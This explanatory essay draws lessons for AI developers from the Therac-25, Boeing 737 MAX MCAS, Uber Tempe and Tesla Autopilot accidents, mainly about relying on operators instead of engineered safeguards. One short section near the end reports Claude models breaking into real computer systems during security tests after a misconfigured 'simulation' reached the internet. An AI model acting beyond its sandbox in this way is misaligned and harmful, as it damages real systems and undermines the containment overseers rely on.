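In November 1985, Canada's radiation regulator asked AECL to make certain malfunctions end the treatment, so that operators couldn't continue by pressing "P". AECL instead reduced the number of times operators could press it from five to three, though one press was enough to fire the beam again in the Tyler accident.

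Three weeks after the first Tyler accident, the same operator made the same correction for another patient, who also died from the overdose. This time the hospital's physicist, Fritz Hager, worked with the operator to reproduce the error, and they found that it appeared only if someone edited the prescription quickly. AECL's engineers had tested the machine for a day after the first accident without reproducing the error. An operator with practice at the job typed faster than they did and so was more likely to trigger it.

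The Therac-20 had the same software error. At the University of Chicago, students learning to use that machine edited prescriptions in unusual ways and sometimes blew its fuses three times a week. The independent circuits kept the beam from turning on, so no patient was hurt. This unusually close comparison between two designs strongly supports putting engineered safeguards ahead of instructions.

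Leveson and Turner conclude that AECL's basic mistakes were poor software engineering and building a machine that depended on software for safety. They worked from lawsuits and government records, and had to infer much of what happened inside the company. They write that the Therac-25 was unusual in involving coding errors, because most computer-related accidents come from errors in the requirements, such as a situation the designers failed to allow for. Thirty years later, in *The Therac-25*, Leveson still described engineers as overconfident in software and noted that software often controls the remaining hardware backups.

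### Boeing 737 MAX: an assumption about pilots

The 737 MAX's software did what its designers had specified. The aircraft's engines were larger than those on earlier 737s and tended to push its nose up in some conditions. Boeing added an automatic function, MCAS (Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System), to push the nose back down by moving the horizontal stabiliser, a surface on the tail. MCAS relied on one of the aircraft's two sensors that measure the angle between the wing and the oncoming air.

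A Lion Air flight crashed in October 2018 and an Ethiopian Airlines flight in March 2019, killing all 346 people on the two planes. On both flights, a sensor gave a false reading and MCAS repeatedly pushed the plane's nose down.

Indonesia and Ethiopia led the investigations, and the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) took part. The NTSB's *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019) examines how Boeing assessed the hazard of unintended MCAS activation. Boeing rated it "major", two categories below "catastrophic", assuming that pilots would recognise the problem and respond correctly. The rating determined how much protection the design needed.

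Boeing had tested pilots' reactions in a simulator by moving the stabiliser directly. It did not simulate a false sensor reading, so the pilots faced none of the other alarms that such a reading would cause.

| What Boeing assumed | What happened on the accident flights |
|---|---|
| Pilots would readily recognise the unintended movement | They also had a vibrating control column warning of a stall, and disagreeing speed and altitude readings |
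| Pilots would immediately counteract it | They did, but MCAS could activate again five seconds later; on the Lion Air flight it activated more than 20 times |
| Pilots would follow the memorised procedure for a runaway stabiliser | Neither crew did so when MCAS first activated; the Ethiopian crew later appear to have used the cutout switches, but the aircraft was still badly out of balance |

In terms of the formula for risk, the assessment needed two probabilities:

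P(crash) = P(false activation) × P(crew does not respond in time, given a false activation)

Boeing assumed that crews would respond promptly and correctly, which in effect set the probability of a late or incorrect response to zero. It could then accept a much higher probability of false activation than if it had allowed for some crews responding too late.

Boeing already had evidence that pilots might not respond to unintended MCAS activation within the four seconds that federal guidance assumes. *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure, 2020) reports that one of the company's test pilots took more than ten seconds to respond in a simulator and judged the result catastrophic. Boeing did not pass this result on to its customers or the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), and no rule required it to.

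The head-CT developer could make the same mistake in a usability test. It might give radiologists one unflagged bleed on an otherwise normal list and record how long they take to find it. But in practice, if an overloaded server caused the missing flag, the radiologist will also have late flags, error notices and colleagues phoning about lost scans.

### What pilots knew about MCAS

The assessment relied on pilots to control a hazard caused by MCAS, but Boeing left MCAS out of their manuals and training, so most pilots didn't know it existed. The House committee cites an internal Boeing email from 2013 about a plan to describe MCAS as part of an existing function in order to avoid stricter certification requirements and effects on pilot training. A Boeing employee authorised to act on the FAA's behalf agreed to the plan.

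Nine days after the Lion Air crash, the FAA ordered a revision of the flight manual. The new text described the effects of a false sensor reading and told pilots to turn the cutout switches off and leave them off. The Ethiopian crew discussed those switches, and the flight data suggest that they used them. But the nose was already too far down, and they had to keep pulling on the controls to hold the aircraft level. The data also suggest that shortly before the crash, the switches were on again and MCAS reactivated. The revision may have helped the crew identify the right procedure, but it didn't make that procedure easy to carry out under those conditions.

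The House committee responded to people who blamed the pilots or the airlines by noting that both captains had more than 5,000 hours each on 737s. A different crew had landed the Lion Air aircraft safely the day before, despite the same fault, with help from an off-duty pilot in the cockpit who recognised the problem and told them which switches to use. That flight shows that a crew could recover, but it doesn't support assuming that any two pilots would do so promptly.

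The committee's Democratic staff wrote its report, and Airline Weekly's *737 MAX Accidents 'Horrific Culmination' of Boeing, FAA Missteps, House Says* reports that Republican members called it partisan. But the NTSB separately reached a similar conclusion about Boeing's assumptions, based on Boeing's safety analysis and the preliminary accident reports.

The NTSB made seven recommendations to the FAA. It said manufacturers should consider every alarm that could accompany a failure and change the design, procedures or training if pilots might not respond as assumed. It also said the FAA should develop methods for testing such assumptions and require manufacturers to use them. The FAA should also set standards for displays that help pilots identify the most urgent action, and require aircraft to have such displays. The remaining recommendation was to alert regulators in other countries.

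A joint study by the FAA and the industry had already reported in 2002 that nobody had a way to estimate how likely human error was with a particular design. An AI developer faces the same difficulty when its safety case includes a claim like "the operator will notice".

### Tempe: an operator as the last safeguard

On the evening of 18 March 2018, one of Uber's automated test cars killed a pedestrian who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. An employee sat in the driver's seat to supervise the car. NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) reconstructs the seconds before the crash from the car's data.

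| Seconds before impact | How the system classified the pedestrian | What the car did |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle, not in the car's path | Continued at 44 mph |
| 5.2 | Unknown object, not moving | Continued |
| 2.6 | Bicycle, not moving | Continued |
| 1.5 | Unknown object, partly in the car's path | Planned to steer around it |
| 1.2 | Bicycle, fully in the car's path | Detected an emergency and held off braking for one second |
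| 0.2 | Bicycle, fully in the car's path | Sounded an alert and began to slow gradually |

The sensors detected the pedestrian early enough, but the software never classified her as a pedestrian. Each time the classification changed, the software discarded her earlier positions, so it couldn't detect that she was crossing the road. Uber also hadn't designed it to account for pedestrians crossing away from marked crossings.

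Uber's engineers built in the one-second delay because they worried that false alarms would make the car brake violently. The delay gave the system time to check the hazard and the operator time to take over, but the car did not alert the operator when the delay began. If the system's maximum braking could no longer prevent a collision, the car only slowed gradually, although harder braking could have reduced the force of the impact. Uber had also disabled Volvo's own emergency braking during automated driving because its radar might interfere with the test system.

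All these choices relied on an attentive operator. Uber's protocol required operators to watch the road with their hands hovering over the wheel. The operator in Tempe was streaming a television show on a phone and spent nearly a third of the trip looking down towards it. Earlier that evening, on the same stretch of road, the operator had looked down towards the phone for 26.5 seconds without a break.

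### A trained operator and an untested safeguard

The NTSB ruled out the operator's knowledge of the system as a factor in this crash. Uber's training lasted at least three weeks, covered the system's limits and included a written test and a driving test. The operator had since completed the route 73 times in automated mode.

The training had covered jaywalking, using motorised dummies on a closed course. Operators told the NTSB that they routinely encountered jaywalkers on test drives, and Uber's cars had driven the route about 50,000 times. Uber had prepared its operators for a hazard that it hadn't designed the software to anticipate. Its trainers and operators knew that jaywalking was a hazard, and that knowledge should have led the company to change the design.

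Uber had also weakened its supervision. Until about five months before the crash, a second employee sat beside the driver to record unusual events. Uber gave both jobs to one person after introducing a tablet that made recording easier. This let it run more cars, but the remaining operator occasionally had to look away from the road to use the tablet. The change also removed someone who might have stopped the driver from using a phone.

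Each car had a camera facing the operator, but supervisors rarely looked at the recordings. Between April 2017 and February 2018, Uber identified 18 operators who had broken its phone policy, then dismissed nine and retrained the other nine. Those cases should have cast doubt on the assumption that operators would stay attentive. Uber had no safety division, and its head of operations also served as safety manager but had no background in safety.

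The NTSB concluded that the probable cause was the operator's failure to monitor the road because they were distracted by the phone. It listed Uber's inadequate risk assessment, poor oversight of operators and lack of measures against operator complacency as contributing factors. The pedestrian's decision to cross there while impaired by drugs and Arizona's weak oversight of testing also contributed.

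Listing the operator first among the causes is debatable. The operator's phone use was plainly a cause, because it broke a clear rule and an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to begin braking or steering. But the NTSB also describes people as very poor at monitoring automation for failures. If that is right, Uber should have designed for inattentive operators, especially after catching 18 of them. Other developers also learn less about what to change when the operator is listed first.

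Uber's later changes were mostly to the system around the operator. It restored the second employee and installed cameras that alert the operator and a supervisor if the person driving looks away for several seconds. It kept Volvo's emergency braking on, removed the one-second delay and enabled the software to predict jaywalking. Volvo's simulations suggested that its braking system might have prevented the crash or made it less severe. In a British test-track reconstruction, a standard model of the car either missed a dummy or hit it at a much lower speed.

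### Tesla's Autopilot: warnings in the manual

Unlike Uber's operators, Tesla's drivers are customers, and the company can't choose or supervise them. In the owner's manual, Tesla tells them to stay alert while Autopilot is on and describes the steering function as intended for motorways and similar roads. But the system allowed them to use it on other roads and to stop paying attention for long periods.

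In May 2016, a Tesla on Autopilot hit a lorry crossing a highway near Williston, Florida, killing the Tesla's driver. In January 2018, another Tesla on Autopilot hit a parked fire engine in Culver City, California. The NTSB gave driver inattention and overreliance on automation as part of the probable cause of both crashes. It also criticised a design that let drivers disengage from driving and use the system in ways the manual warned against. After the Williston crash, it asked six carmakers to find better ways to detect whether drivers were paying attention.

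Tesla recalled about two million cars in the US in December 2023, after an investigation by the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA). The remedy was a software update that made alerts more prominent, added checks on the driver's attention and could suspend the steering function after repeated misuse. The update did not restrict the function to the roads the manual said it was intended for. The suspension is an engineered safeguard, but the alerts are still warnings, and volunteers in the study by Mueller and colleagues adapted to an earlier set of alerts within a month of driving.

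In April 2024, NHTSA opened a review of whether the recall had worked. It had identified crashes in cars that already had the update, and it noted that owners had to opt in to part of the remedy and could easily reverse it. When drivers can switch off a safeguard, those who find it most annoying are likely to go without it, and they may also be the most inclined to look away from the road.

In August 2025, a federal jury in Miami considered Tesla's Autopilot warnings in Benavides v. Tesla. The case concerned a 2019 crash in Key Largo, Florida. A driver using Autopilot reached for a dropped phone, went through a junction and hit a parked vehicle, killing one person standing beside it and seriously injuring another. The driver had a foot on the accelerator, and Tesla argued that the driver alone was to blame.

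The jury found that the design was defective and that Tesla had failed to warn adequately. It held the company 33% responsible. Tesla's share of the $129 million in compensation was about $43 million, and the jury added $200 million in punitive damages, for a total of about $243 million. Tesla said it would appeal.

The jury evidently didn't think the warnings in the manual were enough. Juries don't have to explain their reasoning, so a developer can't learn from the verdict which wording or alert would have been enough.

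### Test environments that were not isolated

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four incidents that year in which its Claude models broke into real computer systems during security tests. The models' instructions described the test environment as a simulation, but a configuration error had connected it to the internet. The safety of the tests depended on the environment being isolated, and this assumption went unchecked. The testers could have checked it before each run by trying to reach an outside address from within the environment.

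### What an accident report can establish

Accident reports are best at explaining how a failure happened. Without the data from the Tempe car, nobody outside Uber would know that the software erased the pedestrian's earlier positions when it reclassified her. Hager's experiments linked the Therac-25 overdose to fast typing clearly enough that AECL could reproduce it. Once a report explains a failure, developers can immediately check whether their own products could fail in the same way.

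Nobody knows how common the failure is. Uber recorded spot checks of its operators only when they revealed a violation, so its records don't show how many checks found nothing wrong. They also don't show on how many trips an operator looked at a phone without the car hitting anyone. One death isn't enough to tell whether such a trip ends in a fatal crash once in a thousand times or once in a million. But the crash does prove that relying on the operator could fail, which is enough to justify a cheap second safeguard.

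*Accident Case Study Analysis of Developmental Automated Driving System Collison* (Appicharla, 2024) uses the Tempe crash to discuss the limits of accident studies. Later analysts depend largely on the official report, which contains only what the investigators could obtain. Hindsight bias makes analysts overestimate what people could have foreseen, and outcome bias makes them judge a decision by its result, so a sound decision can look foolish after bad luck.

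Hindsight makes the Georgia physicist's question to AECL look like an obvious first warning. AECL's quality assurance manager later recalled it among some "rather odd questions". A company with hundreds of customers gets many odd questions, and after an accident people remember the one that mattered. Similarly, if a patient dies from a two-week-old bleed, investigators will turn first to the entry for such bleeds in the head-CT tool's hazard log. To judge the developer fairly, they would also have to count the other entries that looked equally serious at the time.

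The argument that a danger was clear only in hindsight is weaker when someone recognised it before the accident, as Boeing's test pilot did. But the House committee received an estimated 600,000 pages of records, and searching that many pages might turn up alarming messages about almost any aircraft. Researchers could test this by searching the records of comparable aircraft that never crashed, though manufacturers have little reason to hand those over.

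The Lion Air crew who landed safely reported some of the alerts to maintenance staff but did not mention the switches that had saved the aircraft. Their flight is well documented only because the aircraft crashed on its next flight.
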